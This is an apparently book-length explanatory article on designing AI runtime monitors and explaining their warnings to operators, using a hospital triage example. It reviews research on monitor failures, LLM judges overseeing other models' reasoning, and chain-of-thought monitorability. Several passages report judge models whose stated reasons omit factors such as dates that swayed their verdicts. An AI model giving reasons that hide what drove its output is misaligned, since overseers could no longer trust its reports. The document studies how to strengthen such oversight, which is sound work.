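A statistical monitor learns from past data which cases are unusual or likely to go wrong, then scores each new case. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, built one for software that detects people in camera images. Such software can fail silently by returning an empty result when a person is in view. They recorded where the detector had missed someone in a large set of photographs and trained the monitor to predict these failures.

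The monitor compares two descriptions of each image, one from the detector's internal activity and one from DINO, a general-purpose vision model. It turns each description into a list of 64 numbers, treats the two lists as directions in space, and calculates the cosine of the angle between them. This score is 1 when the directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. A score below 0.843 triggers a warning. The researchers chose that threshold to give a false-alarm rate of 5 percent.

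Without the monitor, the detector found 64.3 percent of the people in a set of ordinary photographs. In the photographs that the monitor let through, it found 84.5 percent. When three standard methods for spotting unfamiliar images filtered the photographs instead, the detector found only 65.1 to 65.5 percent. Most of the photographs in the set resembled the training data, so unfamiliarity was a poor sign of failure.

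The comparison makes the new monitor look slightly better than it is, because the standard methods did not learn from labelled failures. When Zimmermann and colleagues replaced the angle with an ordinary classifier and kept the same labels and inputs, the figure was still 83.7 percent. The labels and the choice of inputs seem to matter much more than the angle. The monitor also helped less on unfamiliar images. Across cartoons, sketches, tattoos, bad weather and other unusual images, the detector found an average of 29.1 percent of people without the monitor and 34.2 percent with it.

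Suppose an operator sees a score of 0.79. She knows that it is below the threshold of 0.843, but she can't tell whether the problem is fog, an odd pose or a person behind a car, or where in the image to look. She would also be wrong to read the score as a 79 percent chance that the image is safe, because a cosine isn't a probability. Showing her the score is faithful, since it triggered the warning, but it gives her almost nothing to act on.

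It also helps to say which feature made the case unusual. In the emergency department, the software could replace each value in a patient's record with a typical one, recalculate the score each time, and report the value whose replacement changes the score most. In some records, only the combination of values is unusual. A slow pulse and a high fever are each fairly common, but they rarely occur together because fever normally speeds up the pulse. The explanation then has to include both values.

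Showing similar past cases can also help explain a warning. In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) built a monitor that groups camera images by conditions a person can understand, such as weather, road type, time of day, brightness and contrast. It sorted about 6,100 images into ten groups, each with a representative image and an error rate, so an engineer can see what "conditions like these" refers to. The monitor marked two groups as unreliable, one of them very dark city streets on clear nights.

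A monitor can give readable reasons and still miss most errors. When Salvi and colleagues tested their monitor on new images, it raised few false alarms but flagged only about 4 percent of the images in which the detector had missed something. A monitor that gave warnings at random flagged about half of them. The researchers argue that there was little left to gain because they had already excluded the worst conditions, but by their own figures the detector still missed something in about 40 percent of the remaining images.

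The nurse also needs to know how often a score like this one has pointed to a real problem. The overall 18 percent at the low threshold won't do, because it mixes strong signals (60 percent) with weak ones (8 percent). She should see the figure for signals as strong as the one in front of her. If it comes from few cases, it is also uncertain. The usual formula for the margin of error, with a share p from n cases, is:

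margin of error = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

If 30 of last month's 50 strong warnings were correct, p is 0.6 and the margin is about 14 percentage points. The true share could plausibly be between 46 and 74 percent, so "about 6 in 10" is fair, but "60.0%" is too precise.

The figure also has to come from the system that the monitor is watching. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) describes a monitor that withholds AI agents' answers when they look suspicious. With GPT-4o-mini, it withheld a third of the answers, and the share of tasks that ended in a wrong answer fell from 56 to 33 percent, though a stricter way of scoring cast doubt on this result. With three other models, the withheld answers were no more likely to be wrong than answers picked at random. A hospital that updates its triage model should therefore recalculate the figure before showing it again.

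For a woman ranked fourteenth, the statistical monitor's warning could read: "A pulse of 48 with a temperature of 39.6 °C is a rare combination. Rank 14 may be too low. The assigned rank was too low in about 6 of 10 recent warnings this strong."

### Language models that judge another model

A language model can also act as the monitor. It reads a log of what another AI system did, often with that system's written reasoning, and checks the log against a policy or a list of possible errors. In *Beyond Content Safety* (2026), the monitor reads another model's reasoning one step at a time. For each step, it returns a yes-or-no flag, the type of error, a confidence score, a quotation that locates the error and a short explanation. If it flags a step, the software stops the model being monitored.

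The language model generates the explanation in the same way as any other text, and nothing guarantees that it describes what produced the verdict. The output still looks like a finished warning with the reason included.

Researchers test explanations for omissions by changing a detail that shouldn't matter. If the verdict changes and the explanation doesn't mention that detail, it has left out something that affected the result. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) asked six language models to choose the better of two texts and give a reason. The researchers attached invented labels, such as "1950" and "2025", to 100 pairs of factual answers and 100 pairs of creative texts, then swapped the labels.

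Claude 3 Haiku's choices between creative texts shifted by 71 percentage points towards whichever text had the newer date, and its reasons never mentioned dates. GPT-4o's choices between factual answers shifted by 30 points, and its reasons never mentioned dates either. Two other models mentioned the dates in about half of their reasons for factual answers, but the dates swayed them just as much. The same two models almost never mentioned dates when choosing between creative texts. *The Silent Judge* (2025) found the same pattern in an earlier test.

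These are older models, and choosing between two stories is very different from monitoring a hospital system, so the numbers probably don't apply there. A hospital could still use the same test by giving its monitor the same record twice, with only the name or postcode changed, and checking whether the verdict changes and whether the explanation mentions that detail.

Explanations can also change when the verdict doesn't. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had five small language models compare summaries that carried true, false or no labels about who had written them in *Faithful or Fabricated?*. When a false label left the verdict unchanged, the explanation still differed from the one the model gave without labels by an average of 0.75 to 0.81, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (as different as possible). Some of this difference is presumably rewording, and the number depends on the software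 that compares the texts.

Tapwal and colleagues also tested a remedy. The judging model first had to write notes with quotations from the texts. The software then locked the notes, and the model had to score the texts from them alone. The researchers showed each model false labels and then corrected the labels. Models that answered directly reversed their verdict in 76 to 85 percent of cases, while models with locked notes did so in 5 to 22 percent. Asking the models to consider set criteria without locking any notes barely helped.

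Part of the improvement probably comes from ties. Models with locked notes called two summaries equally good much more often, which was usually right because most of the pairs were paraphrases of each other. A stable verdict can also be wrong, and the researchers reported no repeated runs or confidence intervals.

### Evidence that a person can check

The nurse can look up a quotation, even though she can't check whether an explanation describes what happened inside a language model. Software can do part of the lookup for her. In *Context2Agent Bench* (2026), a language model judges whether an AI agent's files contain certain business rules, and it must support each "present" verdict with an exact quotation. A program then searches the files for those words, ignoring differences in spacing and capitals. If the program doesn't find them, it changes the verdict to "absent".

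The reader also needs to know where the quoted words come from. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (2026) is about investigators who reconstruct an AI agent's actions from its logs. A finding can be correct but unsupported, for example if it cites "in-3" and nothing in the evidence shows which record that is. A warning should therefore quote the words and give the record they come from and the time.

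An exact quotation can still mislead if the model picked only the evidence for one side. The judges in *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) could return an undecided verdict when the evidence was mixed, but did so too rarely. When the researchers had them list the evidence for and against a claim before ruling, they often listed the counterevidence and then ruled against it in the same answer. A monitor could show both lists so that readers can see any evidence the model disregarded.

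A verdict supported by quotations can still be wrong. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a jury of three OpenAI models assessed other models' analyses of security flaws in computer code. The jury saw the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer, but labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect.

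One of those analyses contained the plausible but false claim that hidden characters in a text would make a program reserve too little memory for a copy. The function that measures the text and the functions that copy it all stop at the same character, so there is enough room. The jury unanimously accepted the claim. When the researchers required quoted code for every step of the argument, the jury made the opposite mistake and labelled almost no analysis as correct. A human expert with the same material agreed moderately well with the original human labels, but the jury agreed only slightly with the expert or with those labels.

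Sometimes the log doesn't contain the decisive evidence. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) points out that a record of an agent's actions may not show what happened to the files it worked on. A judge that sees only the record must rely on assumptions, so the paper proposes letting it gather evidence itself. Similarly, a nurse can check in person whether the man is struggling to breathe, which a triage log can't show.

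Logs that contain a model's own reasoning need extra care, because a quotation from them proves what the model wrote but may not show what drove its answer. *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reviews earlier research in which models rarely mentioned the hints that had swayed their answers. Li and colleagues add that a summary of the reasoning can omit doubts and corrections in the original, although they did not test this.

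Published accuracy figures don't help much in judging a monitor's explanations because, according to *ConsisGuard* (2026), most evaluations of safety filters that write explanations still score mainly the final decision. A hospital that wants to show the explanations to nurses should have someone check a sample of them against the records.

Suppose the hospital adds a language model that compares nurses' written notes with the data behind each rank. Its warning about the man could read: "Possible mismatch. Triage note, 14:04: 'can't finish a sentence.' Main complaint in the ranking data: 'cough.' Rank 11 may be too low." The nurse can check both quotations in a few seconds without trusting any account of how the language model produced the warning.

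### Offline, undecided or silent

A screen without warnings can mean several things, and the software has to keep them apart.

| State | What has happened | What the screen could show |
|---|---|---|
| No fault found | The monitor checked the record and found nothing | "Inputs checked 14:12, no fault found" |
| Undecided | The monitor is waiting for a reading that isn't due yet | "Oxygen reading due by 14:12" |
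| Not checked | The monitor couldn't read the record | "Not checked" |
| Offline | The monitor has stopped working | "Monitor offline since 13:40" |

A crashed monitor can't report its own crash, so the screen has to detect it. The monitor could send a signal every minute, and the screen could switch to "offline" if three minutes pass without one. If the nurse is then supposed to check records herself, the switch should also interrupt her, because it meets the process industry's definition of an alarm.

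A running monitor can also miss most of what it should check. The air traffic monitor discards speech it can't interpret, and a controller who sees no warnings can't tell how much it discarded. In the emergency department, a line such as "28 of 30 records checked" would show staff that two records were not checked.

A monitor that runs only when new data arrive may never detect that a reading is overdue, because nothing triggers the check. Luvini and colleagues solve this by adding an empty observation at the current time, so that the monitor can detect a missed deadline even when no data arrive. Without something similar, the rule about oxygen readings could fail to protect patients whose readings are overdue.

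An undecided result shouldn't look like a pass. "Not yet violated" is accurate, but a busy reader could easily take it to mean that all is well. Stating when the answer is due is more useful, because it also tells the reader when to look again.

Designers can also decide how a monitor responds to meaningless input. Zimmermann and colleagues argue that a safety monitor should warn when its input is random, and they designed theirs to do so. Two random directions in a 64-dimensional space are almost always nearly at right angles, so if the two descriptions of an image are meaningless, the score should fall below the threshold and trigger a warning.

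Even a working monitor that has checked everything can miss problems. At the high threshold, 20 seriously under-ranked patients a month are among the 9,950 who trigger no warning. A patient with no warning therefore has about a 0.2 percent chance of being seriously under-ranked, down from 0.5 percent without monitoring. If the monitor is offline, the chance is still 0.5 percent, and without a status line the nurse cannot tell the two situations apart.

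In the photograph test, the detector still missed about 15 percent of the people in images the monitor let through. A green tick next to a patient's name would suggest far more certainty than figures like these support. The invented monitor checks only the inputs, so the most the screen can accurately show for a patient without a warning is "no missing or unusual inputs found".

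## Showing what a simulation predicts

The monitors described so far check data that already exist. A simulation can also lead to a warning about something that hasn't happened yet, for example that a patient will probably get worse before a doctor sees him.

### Running the waiting room forward

To make a forecast, software copies the current situation into a model of the world and runs it forward under the AI system's present plan. In an emergency department, for example, the copy includes the waiting patients, their priority ranks and the staff on duty, and the plan is to call patients in order of rank. Each run has its own random events, such as new arrivals, treatment times and the course of each illness. The software repeats this, say, 100 times and counts the runs that end badly.

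Someone has to define a bad ending in advance. Suppose it means that the man who is short of breath deteriorates within the next two hours, before a doctor sees him. This happens in 30 of the 100 runs. The software then moves him from eleventh place to third and runs the simulation another 100 times. The bad ending now happens in only 8 runs.

A simulation that starts from the current situation can also repeat the original fault. The man's oxygen reading is missing, and if the simulator fills it in with the same typical value as the ranking model, every run starts from the same mistake. The simulator should instead draw a different level for each run, based on earlier patients with the same complaint. Suppose it draws a low level in 35 of the first 100 runs, and 26 of those end badly, while 4 of the 65 runs with a normal level end badly. Measuring his oxygen would then change the forecast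 chance of a bad outcome to 74 percent if the level is low or 6 percent if it is normal. Since the measurement takes two minutes, the nurse should probably take it before she moves anyone.

*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath et al., 2026) describes a similar process in Agent Mallard, experimental software that plans instructions for aircraft. Every few seconds, Mallard simulates up to an hour of traffic, with varying winds, slow pilot responses and a 15-minute loss of radio contact. If two aircraft come too close in the simulation, it tries a standard solution, such as moving both to parallel lanes. It then simulates the whole airspace again, because the solution may put one of them in the path of a third aircraft.

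The hospital should also simulate the whole waiting room, because moving the man to third place delays eight other patients. If those patients have five more deteriorations over the 100 runs, the net benefit is 17 fewer deteriorations, but a display covering only the man would show 22 fewer.

Mallard accepts a plan only if the aircraft stay apart in every scenario it tries. That standard wouldn't work in a waiting room, because almost any patient deteriorates in at least one simulated run. The nurse needs to know the share of runs that end badly.

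### Separating the effect of an action from luck

Two sets of runs can differ by chance. If the first set happened to include more ambulance arrivals, the man would do worse in it whatever his rank. The software can prevent this by using the same random events in both sets, so that only his place in the queue differs. In *Look Back*, Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) use this idea to train AI agents. They prove conditions under which comparing outcomes under the same randomness gives a less noisy estimate of what an action achieved.

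Matched runs also give the nurse more information. Moving up the queue can only bring the doctor sooner, so the 100 pairs of runs fall into three groups. In 70 pairs the man is fine under either plan, in 22 he deteriorates only if he stays eleventh, and in 8 he deteriorates under both plans because even third place is too late.

The estimate also becomes somewhat more precise. With two unrelated sets of n runs and bad shares p₁ and p₂, the margin of error for the difference is:

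margin of error = 1.96 × √(p₁ × (1 − p₁) ÷ n + p₂ × (1 − p₂) ÷ n)

Here the margin is about 10 percentage points. With matched runs, the difference is the share of pairs in which moving him helps, so the formula for a single share applies and the margin is about 8 points.

### Errors that more runs don't reduce

The 30 percent forecast has a margin of error of 9 percentage points with 100 runs and about 1 point with 10,000. This margin covers only the spread between runs. If breathless patients deteriorate too often in the simulator, every run has the same error, and the forecast can be wrong even when the margin is small.

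The hospital can find such an error by comparing forecasts with what happened to real patients. Suppose it ran the simulator for several months before launch without showing anyone the results, and 30 of the 200 patients with forecasts close to 30 percent deteriorated before a doctor saw them. That is 15 percent, with a margin of error of about 5 points, so the simulator overestimated this risk by a factor of about two.

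The comparison becomes harder after launch. If a nurse moves a patient up because of a warning and he stays well, nobody learns what would have happened otherwise, and a warning that worked can look like a false alarm. Counting only the patients whom nobody moved would make the simulator appear to overestimate risk more than it does, because the nurses probably left the ones who looked well. The results from before launch are better evidence, at least until the hospital changes the simulator or the way the department works.

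### What the warning should state

A forecast needs a time horizon, because a patient has more time to deteriorate in a longer run. The warning should also give the share of runs that end badly, how much the alternative changes that share, the main assumptions, and the simulator's past error. The table shows how the warning changes once the hospital knows that the simulator has been overestimating risk.

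| | Before the check | After the check |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Next two hours | Next two hours |
| Risk in eleventh place | 30 in 100 | About 15 in 100 |
| Risk in third place | 8 in 100 | About 4 in 100 |
| Difference for this patient | 22 fewer in 100 | About 11 fewer in 100 |
| Main assumption | Oxygen level unknown, range taken from similar patients | The same |
| Past error | Unknown | Forecasts near 30 percent were about twice too high |

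The corrected figure for third place assumes that the simulator exaggerates low risks as much as high ones, which the hospital should check separately.

The nurse should see the corrected figure first. If the screen showed 30 in 100 with a note that such forecasts are twice as high as they should be, she would have to correct the figure herself during a busy shift. The software should also use the corrected figure to decide whether to interrupt her. If the threshold is 20 in 100, the corrected forecast of 15 in 100 doesn't reach it, although the missing reading still triggers its own warning.

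She also needs to know how long she has to act. In *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*, Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025) describe power grid engineers who work out solutions by hand and check them in simulations. Each action has a "last time to decide", which is the deadline minus the time the action takes to work. If a doctor should see the man by 15:00 and freeing a cubicle takes 15 minutes, the nurse has until 14:45.

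The warning could read: "This patient has about a 15 in 100 risk of getting worse in the next two hours before a doctor sees him. If he were third in the queue, the risk would be about 4 in 100. His oxygen level is unknown. These estimates have been corrected for past overestimates. A decision is needed by 14:45."

### Showing the spread of outcomes

A quantile dot plot can show when the man might get worse, which a figure such as 15 in 100 doesn't. It places dots along a scale, and each dot represents an equal share of the possible outcomes. The plots in *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions* (2020) had 20 dots, each standing for a 5 percent chance.

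For the man, the dots could mark times when he might deteriorate, with a vertical line at the time when a doctor will probably see him. At his present rank, three of the 20 dots fall before the line. If he moves to third place, the line moves earlier, the dots stay where they are, and only about one falls before it. Using a single line simplifies the forecast, because the waiting time also varies between runs.

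*Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making* (Fernandes, Walls and colleagues, 2018) tested dot plots in an experiment that rewarded people for good decisions about when to catch a bus. The comparison group saw only a single predicted arrival time, according to *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (2023), which re-analysed the experiment. Dot plots made people's decisions more consistent. The standard deviation within each person's results was 3 percentage points, against about 7 in the comparison group. Graphs of cumulative probability did nearly as well. Both did better than text, where the results depended on which probability the text gave.

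The nurse may benefit less than the bus passengers did. *Communicating Uncertainty and Risk in Air Quality Maps* (2020) notes that people in the bus studies saw when the bus came after each decision, which may have helped them learn to use the displays. The nurse rarely gets such feedback, because she can't see what would have happened under the other plan. She may also need training. In pilot tests for *From Delays to Densities* (2024), people unfamiliar with dot plots found them fuzzier than smooth probability curves at first, but more concrete after an explanation.

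A shaded band around a forecast is more familiar but can mislead. Fygenson, Padilla and Matzen (2026), in *Mixed Uncertainty in One View*, describe earlier experiments in which people decided whether to shut off electricity before strong winds. People were more cautious when the chart showed a 95 percent range than when it showed a 50 percent range, perhaps because they looked only at whether the band crossed the danger line. The 95 percent range is wider, so it can cross the line when the 50 percent range for the same forecast does not.

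### Watching an alternative play out

A simulation can also show visually what would happen if an AI system acted differently. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) built a display that does this for AI agents driving a car in a simple motorway simulation. The software makes the agent take its second-choice action once, then lets it drive normally for a few steps. A video shows the result as a red car moving away from the agent's green car.

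The researchers trained three agents with different rewards for speed, changing lanes and keeping to the right-hand lane. Participants had to work out which of two rewards mattered more to each agent. In the first study, 115 people each saw one type of explanation. In the second, 49 people saw all three types except the plain summary. The bars in the table showed how much of each reward the agent expected from an action.

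| Explanation | Correct in study 1 | Correct in study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Summary video without alternatives | 31% | Not tested |
| Video of the alternative | 42% | 40% |
| Bars of expected rewards | 45% | 48% |
| Video and bars | 64% | 63% |

Combining the two explanations was clearly better than using either alone, but people didn't like the combination. In the second study, 26 of the 49 participants ranked it last, and 28 ranked the video of the alternative first, even though the video had the lowest score. This suggests that a hospital should show figures next to any simulated scene and shouldn't choose a display by asking nurses which they prefer. However, participants only had to understand the agents, not decide whether to intervene.

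Amitai and colleagues also note that changing one action often makes little difference, because the agent can quickly return to its original course. In the waiting room, the nurse could move the man to third place and the ranking model could move him back at its next update, leaving him almost no better off. The simulated alternative therefore has to match what the software will do after she intervenes. It should also be an action she can take, and the agent's second choice may not be one.

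A simulation can also help explain why an AI system acted as it did. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for automated cars. If a passenger asks why the car changed lanes, the software goes back to a point before the lane change and simulates 100 possible continuations. It compares the runs in which the car changes lanes with those in which it doesn't, and looks for features that correlate with the lane change. In one example, the explanation is that changing lanes saves time because the vehicle ahead is slowing down.

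In a survey of 200 people, participants rated these explanations about as highly as the best ones that other people had written. Participants who had seen explanations also trusted automated cars slightly more. The study did not test whether they could tell when the car was making a mistake, so the extra trust may not have been justified.

The method usually found the same causes when it used far fewer runs and when the researchers made its predictions of other drivers less accurate. This stability is useful, but it means readers can't tell from the explanation whether the predictions behind it were accurate.

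The later paper *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model that can query a driving simulator about what would happen if a vehicle turned or wasn't there, and then summarize the results in an explanation. Across ten scenarios, this raised the rated correctness of the explanations by at least 7.7 percent for each of the five language models tested. But another language model gave the ratings, so the result doesn't show that the explanations help people.

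### When the scene is more convincing than the forecast

The main objection to these displays is that a vivid scene can persuade people more than its accuracy warrants. A nurse who watches the man collapse may remember the collapse and forget that he was fine in most of the runs. The evidence for this is mostly indirect. In *ACTER* (2024), people preferred explanations that showed how different actions would have prevented a failure, but these didn't help them diagnose or correct failures better than simpler explanations. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that explanations of an AI system's predictions left people more confident but no more accurate than the predictions alone. A direct test would use a simulator that is sometimes wrong and compare how people respond to a vivid scene with how they respond to the same forecast in plain figures.

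One remedy is to show how accurate past predictions were. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* with 16 hospital staff, mostly ward managers, who used forecasts of patients' care needs and staff absences to find shifts that needed changing. They saw the forecasts alone, with an uncertainty band, and with the band plus a comparison of earlier forecasts with real outcomes.

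All three versions worked well for finding days that needed action, but many participants misread the band. When they had to name the days with the least uncertain forecast of care needs, their average score was only 0.38 out of 1 with the band and 0.28 with past performance added. Adding past performance helped them find more of the days with the most uncertain absence forecasts, however. Average confidence in their decisions was 5.00 out of 7 without the band, 3.94 with it and 4.44 with past performance added. Only the drop from 5.00 to 3.94 was statistically significant, and confidence was not significantly related to how well people did. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), a display of past performance didn't change how reliable or accurate people thought the AI system was.

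Labels such as "low confidence" are another remedy. Padilla, Powell and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertain About Uncertainty*, studied them earlier, and Fygenson and colleagues tested them in three experiments with 923 people. Participants saw wind forecasts and decided whether to shut off an electrical circuit to prevent a fire. They earned 5 cents for a correct decision, paid 2 cents for each shut-off and lost 10 cents if they left the circuit on and the wind became too strong. If p is the chance of dangerous wind, the average payoffs in cents are:

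shutting off = 5p − 2

leaving on = 5 × (1 − p) − 10p

The two are equal at p = 0.35, so shutting off is the better choice only when the risk is above 35 percent. In the first experiment, a low-confidence label made people shut off the circuit more often at a risk of 25 percent and less often at 50 and 75 percent, pushing them towards the worse choice in each case. The outcomes followed the risk in the chart, so the label added no useful information, but participants had no way to know that.

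Even if a real label meant something, the nurse couldn't tell from "low confidence" whether the predicted risk was too high or too low. She could learn both the direction and the size of the error from "Forecasts like this have been about twice as high as they should have been." Colour is a poor substitute for words. Participants rated red, yellow and green icons as a natural way to show danger, so a red mark for low confidence could make a patient look sicker.

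Showing uncertainty can also discourage people from checking for themselves. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) tested several ways of showing how uncertain a language model's answers were. One of them led people to open fewer links and search the web less, apparently because they relied on the uncertainty information instead. A nurse could likewise take a carefully worded forecast as a reason not to check on the patient.

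The remaining option is to limit when people see the scene. Kent and colleagues propose a simple live display of planned routes, conflict alerts and suggested solutions. A detailed replay, in which controllers can move back and forth through a predicted conflict, is mainly for training and later review. They have prototyped both but haven't yet tested how well the prototypes work with controllers. A team member quoted in *WhatIf* (2026), a paper on a tool for exploring simulated policies, also calls simulation "a learning tool" that helps the team find gaps.

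In the emergency department, the live warning could give only the corrected figures, and staff could open the replays after the shift. Each replay should include several runs, with outcomes shown in proportion to their probabilities. If staff watch 20 runs for a patient with a 15 percent risk of deteriorating, he should deteriorate in three of them.

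## Choosing a form of explanation that improves decisions

The software could faithfully explain the warning about the breathless man's missing oxygen reading in several ways. These explanations differ in the question they answer and in how easily the charge nurse can tell when a warning is wrong.

### Six ways to explain the same warning

Tim Miller, a computer scientist who reviewed research on explanation from philosophy and psychology in 2017, described everyday explanations as contrastive and selected. They are contrastive because people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else. "Why is he eleventh?" could mean "Why isn't he third?" or "Why is he below the woman with the sprained ankle?", and the answers differ. They are selected because people name one or two causes out of many. The man's rank depends on a faulty device, the way the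 model fills gaps, his age and the ten patients above him. The nurse needs to know about the missing reading because she can do something about it, while a technician would want to know about the device.

*Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Veinott and colleagues, 2021) compares a contrast to an experiment. If only one thing changes and the result changes too, that thing made the difference. Several common forms of explanation work this way.

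| Form | Question it answers | Example for the man |
|---|---|---|
| Contributing features | Which data mattered most? | "Rank 11 depends mostly on oxygen level (assumed 97%), pulse (96) and age (44)." |
| Rule | What set off the warning? | "Breathing trouble, and no oxygen reading within 10 minutes of arrival." |
| Similar case | What happened in a case like this? | "On Monday, a breathless patient with no reading had rank 12. Her level turned out to be 87%, and she moved to rank 2." |
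| Counterfactual | What would change the result? | "With a level of 88% instead of the assumed 97%, he would have rank 3." |
| Contrast | Why this and not that? | "The patient with rank 4 has a measured level of 90%. His level of 97% is only an assumption." |
| Dialogue | Whatever the user asks next | The nurse picks or types a question, and the software answers in one of the other forms. |

Each form has a weakness. The nurse can't learn from the list of features what to do, or from the rule how far wrong the rank could be. Monday's patient may have been an unusual example, and Mueller and colleagues warn that randomly chosen examples may not help at all. A hurried reader could take the counterfactual to mean that the man's level really is 88 percent. The contrast depends on a guess about which comparison the nurse has in mind.

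Designers have built many forms of explanation. *Explanation User Interfaces*, a systematic review by Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues (2025), lists simple decision trees that imitate a complex model, highlighted pixels or words, curves that show how a prediction changes with one input, typical examples and counterfactuals. Most interfaces present them as text, pictures or both, though some designers have tried sound and physical objects. The review treats two properties as central: people should be able to explore an explanation and ask follow-up questions, and the interface should adapt to different users. A popular form may not have been shown to help, because, as the review notes, much of the field has relied on researchers' intuition about what a good explanation is, and designers too rarely involve users.

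### Why agreement can rise without better decisions

A good explanation would make people accept correct warnings more often and false ones less often. Many explanations instead make people accept both more often, which increases overreliance.

Suppose nurses act on 70 percent of correct warnings and 40 percent of false ones, and a persuasive explanation raises both figures by 15 percentage points. At the high threshold, where 60 percent of warnings are correct, the share of right decisions rises from 66 to 69 percent. At the low threshold, where only 18 percent are correct, it falls from 62 to 52 percent. The explanation makes nurses act on more warnings without making them better at telling real problems from false alarms, so it helps when most warnings are correct and hurts when most are false.

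In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a more detailed display led participants to follow AI advice more often but did not make them better at recognizing wrong advice. The advice drew on several kinds of data. Participants who saw a single overall recommendation relied on it appropriately in 61.8 percent of cases, meaning that they followed it when it was right and overrode it when it was wrong. The figure rose to 66.9 percent when the interface added separate advice for each kind of data and an explanation in words. Following the advice more often raised the figure because overriding it was usually a mistake. Across the whole experiment, participants overrode the advice in 30.5 percent of trials, and the advice had been right in about two-thirds of those.

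Nearly all the research is about explanations of an AI system's advice, but a runtime warning gives the emergency department nurse a reason to doubt that advice. A persuasive explanation of the rank could therefore make her ignore a correct warning, and a persuasive explanation of the warning could make her override a correct rank.

Researchers can test whether people use the content of an explanation by giving some of them a placebo, a sentence that sounds like a reason but adds no information, such as "The rank may be too low because the monitor found a problem with the rank." If nurses accept warnings with this sentence as often as warnings with a real reason, they are probably responding to the mere presence of an explanation. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) cites earlier research in which explanations increased trust regardless of their quality.

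The effect doesn't always appear. In maze experiments reported in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), people overrelied on the AI about as much when explanations were tedious to follow as when there was no explanation. These explanations were real, so this was not a true placebo test, but it suggests that adding text doesn't automatically make people more trusting. A hospital testing its warnings could compare versions with the real reason, a placebo reason and no reason.

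### Dialogue and counterfactuals in loan decisions

Dialogue seems a natural way to explain things to people, because they can ask for the explanation they need. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025; "XAI" means explainable AI) tested this with loan applications. The original experiment had 245 participants and first appeared in a master's thesis, *Interactive Model Explanations for Greater Intelligibility* (Aishwarya, 2023). The researchers later added 61 people who could question an assistant based on GPT-4.

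Each participant judged ten applications, first alone and then with advice from a model that was right 70 percent of the time. One group saw only the advice. The others could also explore explanations such as important features, counterfactuals and the effect of changing an applicant's details. They used a dashboard, a scripted dialogue, a scripted dialogue that steered them towards the features they had themselves relied on, or the GPT-4 assistant.

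| Group | Agreed with the AI in the end | Kept their own correct answer when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 74% | 57% | 62% | 22 min |
| Dashboard | 86% | 29% | 65% | 34 min |
| Scripted dialogue | 89% | 23% | 67% | 52 min |
| Steered dialogue | 85% | 26% | 64% | 45 min |
| GPT-4 dialogue | 89% | 11% | 63% | 62 min |

When participants were wrong at first and the AI was right, those given an explanation as a scripted dialogue switched to the correct answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for those who saw only the advice. But all four groups with explanations gave up their own correct answers much more often than the advice-only group, and the differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant.

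People who used the assistant with the most natural conversation overrelied the most. They were also worse than the other groups with explanations at identifying which features mattered most to the model. He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand a system better than they do. A later dissertation, *Towards Effective Human-AI Collaboration* (He, 2025), reports that explanations by analogy may have the same effect. A newer model than GPT-4 might give better answers, but it would probably also sound more convincing.

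The times cover the whole session, including questionnaires. Even so, the GPT-4 group took 40 minutes longer than the advice-only group on ten loans, and a charge nurse can't spend nearly that long on a few warnings.

*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) compared four of the other forms by asking 288 people to accept or reject eight loan applications. One group had no AI, and another saw the AI's prediction, confidence and stated accuracy. The other four groups saw the same information plus either similar cases, contributing features, a rule or counterfactuals. The interface gave the AI's accuracy as 83 percent, its score on test data, but the researchers chose loans so that it was right on only five of the eight.

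No form of explanation clearly improved accuracy. Counterfactuals came closest, with a p-value of 0.015, but the researchers had set a stricter threshold of 0.01 because they were testing several hypotheses. Participants found counterfactuals harder to understand than contributing features. They also found the AI's prediction, confidence and accuracy harder to understand with counterfactuals than with no explanation.

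An unplanned analysis estimated the effect of counterfactuals on accuracy as 0.87 on the log-odds scale, with an adjustment of −0.84 when the AI was right. If the model has the usual form, 0.87 is the effect when the AI was wrong, and the sum of the two figures, 0.03, is the effect when it was right. That would suggest counterfactuals helped people reject wrong advice and made almost no difference to how they handled correct advice, which is what a designer would want. Cau and Spano are less optimistic and think counterfactuals may sometimes confuse people when the AI is right.

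Overreliance was still high. On the three loans where the AI was wrong, 72 to 85 percent of participants who saw its advice agreed with it. People also relied on the AI more when it showed high confidence, whether or not it was right.

### When checking is easier than starting again

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the AI's answer. They propose this as the reason so many explanations fail. Most explanations describe how the AI reached its answer, which may not help the person judge whether the answer is correct.

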